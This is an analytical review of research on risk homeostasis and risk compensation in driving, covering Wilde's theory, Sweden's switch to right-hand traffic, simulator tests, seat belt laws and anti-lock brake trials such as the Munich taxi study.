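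Wilde (1986), in *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis*, rejected all seven cases Evans had presented. He argued that one was consistent with the theory, one contained an error, one was irrelevant, one was incomplete or the product of guesswork, and one was unrepresentative. He said the other two ignored changes in the economy or in people's exposure to traffic. He also accused Evans of misunderstanding target risk. But he admitted that answering Evans did not make the theory true, and said researchers should test it with well-controlled field experiments because they could argue indefinitely about old accident statistics.

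The economy was Wilde's best explanation for changes in the death rate, since his own comparison of seven countries had shown road deaths rising and falling with it. Later research supports this link. *Investment in roads and traffic safety* describes a study of 23 rich countries by Gerdtham and Ruhm, who found that road deaths rise by about 2 percent for each percentage point that unemployment falls. In the American recession after 2007, for example, deaths fell by 18 percent in two years, although people drove only slightly less. By 2016 unemployment was almost back to its old level, and deaths had climbed most of the way back.

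Less driving alone can't explain a drop like that, so recessions must also change who drives, or how and when they drive. Wilde would count much of this as a fall in the risk people accept.

Business cycles can't explain the long decline, though. If each percentage point of unemployment cuts deaths by 2 percent, unemployment would have had to rise by almost 40 points to cut deaths per head by 55 percent, and American unemployment was lower in 2024 than in 1972. Growing wealth doesn't help Wilde's theory much either. *Investment in roads and traffic safety* also describes a study of 88 countries by Kopits and Cropper, which found that deaths per head rise with income up to about $8,000 a year in 1985 prices and then fall. If higher wages make people hurry, as Wilde's account of booms suggests, deaths should keep rising. He could answer that richer people also have more to live for, but if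 wealth can either raise or lower accepted risk, his theory doesn't predict whether deaths will rise or fall.

### Sweden and Iceland change sides

Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967. Motor insurance claims fell by about 40 percent and took some six weeks to return to normal. An engineer who expected drivers to behave as before would have predicted more crashes, because they had to unlearn lifelong habits. Road deaths fell from 1,313 in 1966 to 1,077 in 1967, then rose to 1,262 in 1968 and 1,275 in 1969.

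Iceland made the same change in May 1968. Evans's 1991 chapter reports that deaths fell substantially there too, but Iceland normally had so few road deaths a year that much of the drop could have been due to chance.

Wilde saw this as the standard case of people overestimating a danger until they learned otherwise from experience. John Adams gave much the same account at a meeting reported in Commercial Motor's *Adams* (1987). He said that dire warnings in the press and on television had given the whole country a "false sense of insecurity".

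This is good evidence that people react to danger. Evans counts both changeovers among the cases where the reaction more than cancelled the expected effect, an f below −1. But it is much weaker evidence that people have a target level of risk, because anyone may take extra care while doing something unfamiliar and stop when it becomes familiar. Näätänen and Summala's driver, who wants to feel no risk at all, would slow down when the road frightened her and speed up again as the fear wore off. In the economic account, a driver would slow down while a crash seemed more likely.

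All of these accounts predict that accidents will return to about their old level, because once people have learned to drive on the right, it is about as dangerous as driving on the left. The theories differ only in what they predict when a road becomes permanently safer, and the switch was not a good test of that. It did permanently improve drivers' view of oncoming traffic when they overtook, because most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Wilde could argue that drivers offset this benefit too by taking more risks, but traffic was also growing, and a few years of national figures aren't enough to separate these effects.

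The extra care was not all voluntary, either. The Swedish government had run a huge publicity campaign and imposed low speed limits, which it later raised in stages. These limits could have reduced deaths even if drivers had been no more afraid than usual. The timing also suggests that fear of the new rules was not the only cause. The change affected only the last four months of 1967, so deaths in those months would have had to drop by about half to account for the whole year's fall.

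Sweden's later history is harder for Wilde to explain. Road deaths were back up to 1,307 in 1970, or about 16 per 100,000 people. In 2024 they were a little over 200, or about 2 per 100,000. This decline has lasted for decades, unlike the one in 1967.

### Tests in driving simulators

Wilde wanted experiments, and a driving simulator allows researchers to change the danger or the rewards while keeping everything else the same, and to record every accident. Jackson ran such an experiment at Simon Fraser University in Canada and published an article on it with the psychologist Roger Blackman in 1994.

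Twenty-four students each drove four ten-minute sessions. An accident cost them 50 cents in some sessions and $2 in others, and the speed limit was either 40 or 60 km/h. Half the students expected heavier fines for speeding and a speed check every time, while the others expected a check only a quarter of the time. To encourage them to hurry, Jackson offered five cents for every second they beat the average time. A driver therefore had to save ten seconds to offset a 50-cent accident and forty seconds to offset a $2 one. Jackson never actually checked their speeds, and fixed the bonuses in advance.

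Wilde's theory implies that the number of accidents should depend on the price of an accident, which changes how much risk people want, but not on the speed limit. The results seemed to fit this prediction. Raising the price to $2 roughly halved the number of accidents, although the students drove no more slowly. Cutting the speed limit slowed them down, from an average of about 36 km/h to 31 km/h for those who expected strict checks, but made no statistically significant difference to the number of accidents.

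This result is weaker than it looks. The students averaged 0.81 accidents per session under the low limit and 1.06 under the high one, a drop of almost a quarter. With only 24 drivers, that difference could easily be due to chance or to a real benefit from driving more slowly. The result also depends on how Jackson defined an accident, which included running a red light and crossing the centre line three times as well as hitting something. About three quarters of the accidents were run red lights, which drivers avoid more by paying attention than by driving slowly.

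The price of accidents also did not have quite the effect that complete compensation requires. To keep their losses constant, the students needed to have a quarter as many accidents when each cost four times as much. They had about half as many, so they lost about twice as much money. Jackson offered several explanations. The students may have disliked crashing even when it cost them little, which would make the real difference in price less than fourfold. They may have needed more time to learn, or Wilde's theory might not imply constant losses when people also earn money by hurrying. Jackson also listed the possibility that the theory was false, but thought it too early to conclude that.

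Hoyes et al. tested drivers' reactions to danger more directly by having 70 people drive a simulator at Aston University for two short sessions. The cars ahead travelled at 20 to 30 mph in one session and 30 to 40 mph in the other. Oncoming cars went at the same speed in both. Overtaking a faster car takes longer, so a driver who overtook as usual in the session with faster cars would have less time to spare and should crash more often.

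In the riskier session, the drivers went faster and followed the car in front more closely, which should have led to more collisions. But they pulled out less often when they could see an oncoming car, and they had significantly fewer collisions with other vehicles. Hoyes and colleagues called this overcompensation and said it was the clearest support for risk homeostasis so far.

A simpler explanation is that drivers behind a faster car have less reason to overtake it. Hoyes and colleagues anticipated this objection and replied that people in their simulator keep trying to overtake anything travelling at 40 mph or less, and that both people they asked in a pilot study had found the second session more dangerous. But the drivers completed fewer overtakes in that session, so they may have avoided collisions just by staying behind the car in front. Even if they were reacting to the danger,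 homeostasis implies about the same number of collisions in both sessions, not fewer in the second. The researchers admitted that the theory allows almost anything to happen in the short term, so they could have reconciled almost any result with it.

No simulator can show how much danger people accept when they might die. In the doctoral thesis *Risk homeostasis theory in simulated environments*, Hoyes (1992) criticised earlier game-like experiments for rewarding people with points, and tried to imitate physical danger instead. But a driver who crashes in a simulator is not hurt, and some people may crash on purpose out of curiosity. Simulators are better for finding out whether people notice a change and how quickly they adjust to it. In both of these experiments, people changed their driving within minutes, but in that time they had received more feedback than most drivers get from real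 crashes in years.

### Could anything refute the theory?

John Adams, who shared much of Wilde's outlook, called the theory plausible but untestable in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation* (1988). He argued that nobody can measure a target level of risk and that no single index covers all the losses from accidents. He wanted safety campaigners to worry less about protecting people from themselves and more about sharing the danger on the roads fairly. That may be a good aim, but an untestable theory gives a government no reason to expect a safety measure to fail.

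Evans was much less polite, comparing journals that went on debating the theory to ones that might debate whether the earth is flat. In his view, its supporters first made testable claims, changed them each time the data contradicted them, and ended up with a "moving nebulous target" that made no testable claims. He also pointed out that the argument is circular if researchers use crash rates to measure how much risk drivers accept, because explaining crash rates by accepted risk then amounts to saying that crash rates are related to crash rates.

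Evans's charge is justified against some of Wilde's defences, but not against the theory as a whole. Wilde's 1982 statement that the accident rate depends only on the target level of risk can be read in several ways, some of which are easy to test.

| Version of the claim | What would refute it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per hour on the road stay the same in the long run | A large, lasting fall in those losses | Long-run figures for deaths and serious injuries count heavily against it |
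| Losses return to their old level unless accepted risk changes, and researchers measure accepted risk separately | A lasting fall in losses while accepted risk stays the same | Nobody has a good enough measure of accepted risk |
| Losses return to their old level unless accepted risk changes, and the losses themselves show how much risk people accept | Nothing | None is possible |
| Drivers keep their feeling of danger constant | A lasting change in how much danger they feel | Uncertain, and it would not settle what happens to accidents |

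Evans accepted that the claim about feelings might be true. People wearing seat belts on a modern motorway may feel about as safe as people did driving on a country road in 1920. But he wanted researchers to give this idea a different name, to avoid confusion with the claims that accident data had refuted.

The second version in the table is the one worth testing, because Wilde said what changes accepted risk. Fines and bonuses should change it, but better tyres should not. A haulage company could test this by fitting better tyres to half its lorries, chosen at random, while keeping drivers' pay, fines and schedules the same. As a separate measure of the risk drivers accept, it could ask them before and after the change how much extra pay they would want for taking a more dangerous route. If after two years the drivers with better tyres still had lower total losses per hour, and their answers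 had not changed, the theory would have failed for those drivers.

The researchers would have to fix the two years in advance. Jackson reports that Wilde usually allowed at least a year for people to learn how a measure had changed the danger, so his supporters could dismiss an early improvement as temporary. If the researchers waited for decades instead, prices, laws and habits would also change, and his supporters could say that the risk people accept had changed too. Wilde's theory also allows for people taking the extra risk somewhere else, so the researchers would have to count all the drivers' accidents, including those in their own cars, which would make the experiment expensive but still possible.

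## Do people drive more dangerously when they wear seat belts?

Seat belts offer something close to an experimental test of Wilde's theory. A belt makes a crash less harmful, but it doesn't help a car grip, brake or steer. Governments have also made millions of people start wearing belts within a few months, regardless of how much danger those people were willing to accept. If Wilde is right, those drivers should have taken enough extra risks to cancel the benefit, whereas Evans would expect them to drive much as before.

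### Watching drivers on the road

In Newfoundland, the share of drivers wearing seat belts rose from 16 to 77 percent after the province made them compulsory. Lund and Zador (1984), in *Mandatory Belt Use and Driver Risk Taking*, compared driving there before and after the law with driving in Nova Scotia, which had no such law and where belt use stayed about the same. They measured drivers' speeds and following distances, whether they stopped at amber lights, and how they turned left across oncoming traffic. Driving changed in much the same way in both provinces, except that Newfoundlanders became slower relative to Nova Scotians on four-lane expressways. Lund and Zador concluded that risk compensation "seems to have no merit" in explaining what happens to deaths and injuries after belt laws.

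That goes a little too far, but their results do make it very hard to believe that riskier driving cancelled the whole benefit of belts. If fatal crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, a driver would have to go about 16 percent faster, or 93 km/h instead of 80, to cause the 82 percent increase in crashes needed to cancel a belt's benefit. Had all the drivers who started wearing belts in Newfoundland done this, the average speed would have risen by about 8 km/h, which would almost certainly have shown up in a roadside survey. A rise of 1 km/h among the same drivers could easily have gone undetected, though it would give each of them about 5 percent more fatal crashes. The law may also have led people to expect more police on the roads, which would explain the slower expressway speeds and could have hidden a small reaction to the belts.

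### The go-kart experiment

In a more closely controlled experiment, the psychologist Fredrick Streff had 56 students each drive a small go-kart around a clay track about 100 metres long (*Driving Safety and Safety Engineering*, Streff, 1986). They drove 15 laps, took a break and drove 15 more. Streff randomly assigned them to wear a harness throughout, go without one throughout, put one on at the break or take it off at the break. He asked them to drive quickly but at a speed they found comfortable.

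Streff found no overall difference in lap times between the four groups. Everyone tended to get faster with practice, but the students who put the harness on at the break improved more than those who had worn it from the start. Streff's explanation was that a belt makes people feel safer only when they can compare driving with and without it. He and his supervisor, Scott Geller, published the experiment in 1988 as *An Experimental Test of Risk Compensation*.

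His results give this explanation only weak support. The students who put the harness on had been the slowest group in the first 15 laps, when they weren't wearing it, so they had more room to improve. When Streff compared the groups on the last 15 laps alone, the predicted pattern did not appear. The students who took the harness off sped up by about 7 percent, the same as those who never wore it, when the explanation predicts they would slow down.

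The harness may also have made the kart easier to drive. After the first 15 laps, students wearing it said they felt more comfortable than the others did, but not significantly safer. Because a harness holds the driver in place on tight bends, drivers might go faster with it even if they gave no thought to crashing. Driving a go-kart on a fenced track is also a poor guide to how people drive cars. Two thirds of the students said they drove as they did because it was fun or exciting, and their lap times were almost unrelated to how long they had taken to drive to the track on ordinary roads.

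### Janssen's motorway drives

Belt laws in the Netherlands had reduced deaths by less than expected, and the Dutch researcher Wiel Janssen set out to learn why in *Seat Belt Wearing and Driving Behaviour* (1994). People who did not normally wear a belt drove an instrumented car along 10 km of motorway twice, once with the belt and once without. Habitual wearers drove the route with their belts on. The drivers also had to change lanes twice in quick succession and brake in front of a fixed obstacle.

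According to Emous (1990), in the Dutch research magazine article *Automobilist met gordel voelt zich veilig en rijdt onveiliger*, Janssen concluded that feeling protected by a belt made people drive faster and less safely. This is probably the best direct evidence for risk compensation with belts. The participants included habitual non-wearers, whose behaviour a belt law is meant to change, and they drove on a public motorway. But drivers asked to wear a belt on one trip and not on another could have guessed what the experiment was about. The result also shows only that people drove less safely, not that this offset most of the belt's protection.

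Janssen usefully brought the drivers back after a year. A driver who speeds up on the first day with a belt might stop noticing it within a month and slow down again, or might take months to get used to the protection and start taking advantage of it. Streff's experiment lasted only an afternoon at the track, so it could not detect either change.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Suppose a cautious driver drives at 95 km/h without a seat belt and 98 with one, and a bold driver drives at 110 without and 113 with. Each drives 3 km/h faster with a belt. If only the cautious driver chooses to wear one, a roadside observer sees a belted driver at 98 km/h and an unbelted driver at 110. Comparing the two makes it look as if the belt slows people down by 12 km/h, whereas comparing each driver's speed with and without a belt shows the 3 km/h increase.

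Drivers who don't wear seat belts tend to drive more dangerously than those who do. *Seat Belt Usage and Risk Taking in Driving Behavior* (1980) found that unbelted drivers on a Detroit freeway followed the car in front more closely. *Restraint-Use Laws, Use Rates, and Field Effectiveness* (Evans, 1991) compiled seven estimates of how much more often unbelted drivers crash or break traffic laws, which ranged from 28 to 86 percent and averaged 53 percent. The lowest figures came mostly from two-vehicle crashes, where a careful driver can still be hit by a careless one. All this evidence came from places where belts were voluntary, so it mainly shows which drivers chose to wear them.

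Assigning belts at random, as Streff did, deals with that problem. Even then, people's ordinary speeds vary so much that a small experiment can miss a small effect. Comparing each person's driving with and without a belt removes most of this variation, but then practice, boredom and guesses about the experiment's purpose can affect the result.

Geller goes further in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, arguing that only a comparison of the same people under different conditions can test the theory directly. Newfoundland's law provided something very close to that, because most drivers there went from driving without a belt to driving with one and could feel the difference that Streff thought mattered. A comparison with Nova Scotia helped separate the law's effect from other changes over time. Lund and Zador still found no sign that Newfoundland's drivers drove less safely.

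### Adams and the Isles Report

Belt laws began to spread after the Australian state of Victoria passed one in 1970. Evans cites an estimate that the law cut deaths among drivers and front passengers by about 12 percent in its first year, when about half of them wore belts. Campaigners elsewhere promised much larger reductions.

In 1981 John Adams compared road deaths in 18 countries during the 1970s. Deaths had fallen further in the countries without belt laws than in those with them. He concluded that there was no convincing evidence that the laws saved lives, and that they might have moved some of the danger from drivers to pedestrians and cyclists. He developed the argument in *Risk and Freedom* (1985).

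While the British government was considering its own belt law, J. E. Isles of the Department of Transport examined the figures for European countries that already had one. The Isles Report also found no clear sign that the laws had reduced deaths, and raised the possibility that they had harmed other road users. The department did not publish it, and Parliament voted for the law in July 1981. The report became public only in 1985. The department should have published it, but the decision to withhold it is not evidence that Isles was right or wrong.

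Comparisons between countries were too crude to settle the question. The 1973 oil crisis raised fuel prices and led many governments to lower speed limits, and its effects differed from country to country. A government might also pass a seat belt law because its roads were unusually dangerous.

More importantly, a typical belt law should have had only a small effect even if nobody drove differently. If all drivers crash equally often, the expected fall in deaths is

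**E × (new use − old use) / (1 − E × old use)**

where E is the share of deaths that a belt prevents among people who would otherwise die in a crash. With E at 41 percent, a law that doubles belt use from 20 to 40 percent should cut deaths among the people it covers by 8.9 percent. Evans then allowed for the fact that the most careful drivers are usually the first to buckle up, and so have the fewest crashes for belts to help with. He called this "selective recruitment". It lowers the expected fall to 6.7 percent, or about 3 percent of all road deaths, because fewer than half the people killed on the roads are covered by such a law.

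Road deaths often change by more than 3 percent from one year to the next, so Adams and Isles could have found no clear benefit even if drivers had not reacted to belts. Evans blamed the confusion partly on campaigners who had promised enormous reductions in deaths, because people looked for a special explanation when those reductions did not appear.

### Britain's law of 1983

Britain's law should have been easier to judge because it raised belt use so much, from 40 percent to over 90, after it took effect on 31 January 1983. Under Evans's fuller formula, a rise from 40 to 90 percent should cut driver deaths by about 26 percent. The predicted fall is so large partly because such a law reaches the reluctant drivers, who crash most often.

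The statisticians Andrew Harvey and James Durbin (1986) used monthly figures from before the seat belt law to project how many people would have died without it. They estimated that the law had cut deaths by about 18 percent among drivers and 25 percent among front-seat passengers. But about 8 percent more pedestrians and 13 percent more cyclists had died than projected, as would be expected if belts made drivers less careful.

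Adams doubted that seat belts caused much of the fall in drivers' deaths. Britain had introduced new breath tests for drunk drivers in the same year, and he pointed out that deaths fell most late at night, when people are most likely to drive after drinking. Belts work equally well at any hour, so he had good reason to suspect that the breath tests were responsible. But drunk drivers are less likely than sober ones to wear belts by choice, so a law requiring belts could also save the most lives at night.

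Breath tests do not explain the extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists, since sober drivers should hit fewer people, so these deaths are the strongest part of Adams's case. But only about 300 cyclists died in Britain each year, so a 13 percent rise is about 40 people, and an increase in cycling could account for some of them. Harvey and Durbin also had only one law to study, so the effect of anything else that changed in Britain in early 1983 would look like an effect of belts.

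### The American state laws

US states passed their own seat belt laws, which gave researchers many more chances to study the effects. New York's law took effect in December 1984, and every other state except New Hampshire followed over the next eleven years. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, combined yearly traffic deaths in each state from 1983 to 1997 with surveys of belt use.

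Cohen and Einav found that higher seat belt use went with fewer deaths in cars once they allowed for lasting differences between states. Without that adjustment, higher belt use went with more deaths, both inside and outside cars. Earlier researchers had taken similar results as evidence that belts made people drive dangerously. Such results can also arise because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous, and because a state where deaths are rising may campaign harder for belts.

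Cohen and Einav still had to account for states promoting belts in response to rising deaths, so they used only the changes in belt use that the laws had produced. They first estimated how much each kind of law raised belt use. "Secondary" laws, which let police fine someone for not wearing a belt only after stopping them for another offence, raised it by about 11 percentage points. "Primary" laws, which let police stop drivers for the missing belt alone, raised it by about 22. They then estimated how deaths changed with these increases in belt use.

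The method works only if states did not time their belt laws according to trends in deaths, and if the laws affected deaths only by changing belt use. Cohen and Einav argued that the timing depended mostly on politics and crowded legislative calendars, and they found no sign that deaths followed a particular trend before the laws passed. The second condition is harder to check, because a state might run a general road safety campaign when it passes a belt law.

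Cohen and Einav estimated that a 10 percent increase in belt use cut deaths in cars by about 1.3 percent. They estimated that raising national use from 68 to 90 percent would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536. They found that belt use had no significant effect on deaths among people outside cars.

However, when Cohen and Einav looked at the laws directly instead of at belt use, one version of their analysis linked primary laws to about 8 percent more deaths outside cars. The link disappeared when they used the number of deaths per mile instead of its logarithm. They concluded that something other than belts explained the link, which may be right, but they did not identify what it was.

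David Houston and Lilliard Richardson (2007) found nearly the opposite in *Risk Compensation or Risk Reduction?*, using data from 1985 to 2002. States with higher belt use had lower death rates among pedestrians and other people outside cars, after allowing for other safety laws. Death rates among motorcyclists also fell after belt laws. Perhaps fastening a belt reminds drivers to take care. But car seat belts don't directly protect motorcyclists, so states with more belt use could also have been improving road safety in ways the researchers had not measured. In that case, belts would not explain all of the fall in deaths inside cars.

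Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated Cohen and Einav's analysis and extended it to 2019, by which time another 21 states had moved from secondary to primary laws. They also used newer methods, because the usual ones can give misleading results when a law's effect grows over time or differs between states. Primary laws cut deaths in cars by 5 to 9 percent. Before these laws took effect, trends in deaths were similar in states that adopted them and states that didn't. Deaths then dropped in the adopting states and stayed lower. Secondary laws had a weaker effect, which was close to zero when estimated with one of the newer methods.

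Most of Anderson and colleagues' estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But when they gave populous states more weight, upgrading from a secondary to a primary law was associated with more of these deaths in three of four versions of the analysis. They acknowledged that this was consistent with drivers taking more risks. Researchers who try many versions of an analysis will get some odd results by chance, but enough versions have now shown an increase in deaths outside cars that a small effect on pedestrians remains possible.

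### What crash records leave out

Maheshri and Winston object to police records because they cover only drivers who crashed. They also distrust crash tests, which measure how well a belt protects a dummy at a speed the engineers chose, whereas real drivers choose their own speed.

Suppose belts halve the chance that a driver dies in a crash, but drivers wearing them have 20 percent more crashes. Suppose also that one crash in 200 kills a pedestrian. The table shows the results for a group of drivers who would have 1,000 crashes without belts.

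| | Without belts | With belts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 1,000 | 1,200 | Up 20% |
| Driver deaths per 100 crashes | 2 | 1 | Down 50% |
| Driver deaths | 20 | 12 | Down 40% |
| Pedestrian deaths | 5 | 6 | Up 20% |
| All deaths | 25 | 18 | Down 28% |

A researcher with perfect police records of these drivers' crashes could calculate the second row and would report that belts cut deaths by 50 percent. Driver deaths actually fell by 40 percent, so f for drivers is −0.2. If nobody had driven differently, total deaths would have fallen by 40 percent, from 25 to 15. They actually fell by 28 percent, so f for everyone together is −0.3.

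Something similar may have happened in New Jersey. Peter Asch and colleagues (1991) found that after the state's belt law, deaths per accident fell but the number of accidents rose. Cohen and Einav looked for the same pattern in 17 states and found no significant change in the number of accidents. Neither result is very reliable, because police never hear about many minor accidents, and states differ in which ones they record.

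Police records have a further weakness once belts are compulsory. Drivers who survive a crash without a belt can tell the police they were wearing one, to avoid a fine. Some unbelted survivors are then recorded as belted, and because drivers who die can't make the same claim, the records make belts look more effective than they are.

Evans tried to avoid some of these problems by comparing belted and unbelted people in the same car, who had been in the same crash. Maheshri and Winston reasonably object that people who travel with someone whose belt habit differs from theirs may be unusual. The method still leaves out everyone who did not crash, so it can estimate only how much a belt helps in a crash.

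### How large is the gap?

Maheshri and Winston argue that these problems are serious by comparing the results of different methods. Crash tests and police records mostly suggest that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60 percent, while studies of state laws find reductions of only 4 to 9 percent. Maheshri and Winston accept that the studies measure somewhat different things, but they think the gap shows how badly researchers go wrong when they look only at crashes and ignore drivers' reactions.

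The figures differ mostly because the larger ones measure how much a belt protects a person in a crash, while the smaller ones measure how much deaths fall across a whole state when a law persuades perhaps one person in five to start wearing a belt. Before American states had belt laws, about 30 percent of people wore belts on average. If a primary law raises use by 22 percentage points from there, Evans's fuller formula predicts that deaths will fall by about 8 percent, even assuming that each belt prevents 41 percent of deaths in crashes and that nobody drives differently. Anderson and colleagues found falls of 5 to 9 percent. For a secondary law, the formula predicts a fall of 4 percent, about the same as Cohen and Einav's estimate.

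Dividing the observed falls for primary laws by the predicted one gives an f between about −0.4 and 0.1. The calculation is rough because the formula is for drivers and the observed deaths include passengers. Drivers may have lost a fair part of the benefit, but the result rules out anything close to a complete offset for people in cars. Evans put f for belts between −0.1 and 0.2, partly because deaths after belt laws had roughly matched his predictions, but the newer evidence doesn't justify a range that narrow.

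Maheshri and Winston also point out that American belt use rose from about 70 to 92 percent between 2000 and 2023, while road deaths fell by only about 2 percent. But Americans drove almost a fifth more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by about 18 percent. They say it is hard to think of other changes that could have hidden a larger benefit from belts. Smartphones are an obvious one, and drivers sped up during the pandemic. So much changed over those 23 years that we can learn very little about belts from the comparison.

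Maheshri and Winston's central criticism of crash data is still correct, but they do not discuss the studies by Lund and Zador, Streff, and Janssen, which all observed people who had not crashed. Lund and Zador's Newfoundland study is the most useful of these for judging a law, because it covered ordinary drivers on ordinary roads. If crashes rise with the fourth power of speed, drivers would have to go about 5 percent faster to have 20 percent more crashes. If the Newfoundlanders who started wearing belts had sped up that much, the average speed on an 80 km/h road would have risen by more than 2 km/h compared with Nova Scotia. Lund and Zador found no such rise, though Janssen's results are a reason to think that some drivers do speed up a little.

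Roadside observers cannot see all the risks that seat belts might encourage. Someone who feels safe in a belt might drive in a snowstorm instead of staying home, to use Maheshri and Winston's example, or might pay less attention to the road without driving any faster. Some of this extra danger should show up in the number of people killed outside cars, because a driver's belt does not protect them.

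Allowing for the usual margin of error, Cohen and Einav's figures imply that raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent could change deaths among people outside cars by anything from a fall of about 8 percent to a rise of about 6 percent. About 5,000 people outside cars died each year in the period they studied, so the worst case is nearly 300 more deaths a year. That would be a serious harm to people who had no say in whether drivers wore belts, but the added deaths would be far fewer than the 1,500 lives a year that higher belt use would save inside cars, even by their lower estimate.

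## Better brakes, airbags and driver assistance

Most accounts of risk compensation expect drivers to react more strongly to better brakes and tyres than to seat belts, because brakes and tyres help at every bend and traffic light. Two studies from 1976 measured such reactions. In one, Evans and Herman's gap experiment, the experimenters set the car to accelerate faster, and drivers used up about three quarters of the extra margin this gave them. The same people drove with both settings, so the result can't be due to bolder people choosing the faster car. But they practised standing starts before each series of trials, so they knew the car's acceleration far better than most people know the effects of a new safety device.

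The other study, by Rumar and colleagues, likewise found that Swedish drivers with studded tyres used up only part of the extra grip. Neither study counted crashes.

In 1990 an expert group at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, reviewed the research on how drivers adapt to safety measures. Pfafferott summarises its conclusions in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*. The group thought studded tyres had improved safety overall, even though drivers had clearly adapted to them. It also thought drivers had clearly adapted to anti-lock brakes, but found no proof that the brakes had improved safety. Its judgment on anti-lock brakes relied heavily on an experiment with taxis in Munich.

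### The Munich taxis

When a driver brakes hard, the wheels can lock and slide, leaving her unable to steer. Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels turning, so she can brake fully and still steer round an obstacle. They usually shorten the stopping distance on wet roads too. Test-track experiments confirmed these advantages. Evans's 1991 chapter cites a forecast by Langwieder that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany would reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent.

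*Improved safety through improved technical measures?* (Aschenbrenner and Biehl, 1994) describes a test of this forecast against Wilde's theory, which implies that anti-lock brakes won't reduce accidents in the long run. The researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to otherwise identical cabs with or without the brakes, and collected accident records from 1981 to 1983. Random assignment rules out a selection effect, which makes this a much better test than most studies of car safety.

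Wilde reports in *Target Risk* that the taxis had 747 accidents in the three years. Cabs with anti-lock brakes had slightly more than their share of these, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their accidents were no less severe. These cabs had somewhat fewer accidents in which the taxi driver was at fault, but clearly more in which he was not at fault.

The researchers also hid instruments in ten taxis with anti-lock brakes and ten without, and found that the drivers with anti-lock brakes braked very hard more often. Observers then posed as passengers on 113 trips, without being told which brakes the cab had. Drivers with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lane less accurately and left themselves less clear road ahead. They also caused more near misses, in which someone had to act quickly to avoid a collision. By Wilde's account, they drove faster at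 only one of the four points where the observers measured speed.

This is strong evidence of risk compensation, because drivers were assigned to cabs at random and the observers could not have favoured either kind. It is weaker evidence that the drivers cancelled the whole benefit. If the two groups were about the same size, chance alone could have made their accident totals differ by up to about 14 percent, so the trial could easily have missed a benefit of 5 percent. Langwieder's forecast was also for severe crashes, whereas most city taxi accidents are minor.

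The figures on fault suggest another reason why the total did not fall. When a cab stops sooner, the car behind is more likely to hit it. If anti-lock brakes prevented some collisions with the car in front but led to others from behind, the total could have stayed the same even if taxi drivers took no extra risks.

In a further year of the study, the taxi company made drivers pay part of the cost of repairs and threatened to dismiss those with very bad records. Accidents fell sharply, but cabs with anti-lock brakes still did no better than the others overall and had more accidents on slippery roads.

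Wilde says his theory predicts both results. In his view, better brakes left the accident rate unchanged because they did not affect how much risk drivers accepted, while repair bills lowered the rate by making drivers accept less risk. But, as with the trading stamps in the American mines, almost any theory predicts that people will have fewer accidents when accidents cost them money. The new rule also applied to all the drivers at once, so there was no comparison group, and drivers who had to pay for dents had a good reason not to report them.

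Evans thought drivers in the same trial had offset only part of the brakes' benefit. In his view, the brakes had made drivers too bold on snow and ice, but the crashes this caused were milder than the ones the brakes prevented, so total harm had fallen. That is hard to reconcile with the finding that severity was about the same in both groups. The trial seems to support a conclusion between the two views: drivers offset a good part of the benefit, and there were too few accidents to tell whether any remained.

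Taxi drivers may also react more to better brakes than most drivers do, because they drive all day and soon learn what their brakes can do, and because they earn more if they hurry.

### Following distances in Oslo

Fridulf Sagberg and colleagues looked for the same reaction in Norway, but without assigning cabs to drivers. For *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), they filmed 213 taxis on their way to Oslo airport and gave the drivers a questionnaire when they arrived. The researchers expected drivers to react more to anti-lock brakes than to airbags.

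According to Vrolix, taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle in front by 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2.8 seconds for taxis without them. At 80 km/h that is a difference of about 13 metres. Anti-lock brakes would rarely shorten a stop by that much on a dry road, so these drivers had probably given up more distance than the brakes saved. They still had time to react, since an attentive driver usually needs one to two seconds.

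The taxis with anti-lock brakes went no faster than the others, but traffic was dense enough that drivers may not have been able to choose their speed. The drivers with anti-lock brakes wore seat belts less often and changed lanes less. Both differences could be due to the drivers' backgrounds or other features of their cars, so the two groups differed in more than their brakes. The drivers with anti-lock brakes still followed more closely after the researchers allowed for the differences they had measured. This also fits the Munich results, which selection could not have caused.

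### Crashes with anti-lock brakes

In the United States, General Motors made anti-lock brakes standard on seven 1992 models that had not offered them in 1991. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) compared the two model years using police records from five states. Evans worked for General Motors at the time.

Evans did not know how far the cars had travelled, so he compared the kinds of crash they had. In Texas, 20.0 percent of the older cars' crashes were on wet roads, against 15.7 percent of the newer cars'. Some of that gap was not due to the brakes, because other 1992 models also had a smaller share of their crashes on wet roads than other 1991 models did. After correcting for this, he estimated that anti-lock brakes cut the risk of a crash on a wet road by 18 percent in Texas and 10 percent in the five states together. These figures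 assume that the brakes did not change the risk of a crash on dry roads.

The table gives his main results for the five states. The last column suggests a likely reason for each.

| Kind of crash | Change with anti-lock brakes | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any crash on a wet road | Down 10% | The car keeps its grip |
| Hitting a pedestrian | Down 22% | The driver can steer while braking |
| Running into the car in front on a wet road | Down 32% | The car stops sooner |
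| Being hit from behind on a wet road | Up 30% | The car behind can't stop as soon |
| Rolling over | Up 39% | Faster driving, or swerving off the road |

The pedestrian figure could just about be due to chance. The two figures for collisions between cars fit the pattern in Munich, where taxis with anti-lock brakes had more accidents that were not their drivers' fault. That problem should have shrunk as anti-lock brakes spread, because more of the cars behind had them too.

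If a fifth of all crashes happen on wet roads, a 10 percent fall in those crashes would reduce the total by only 2 percent. A trial like the one in Munich would need about 40,000 accidents to detect a change that small. Insurance studies that found no effect may have been too small.

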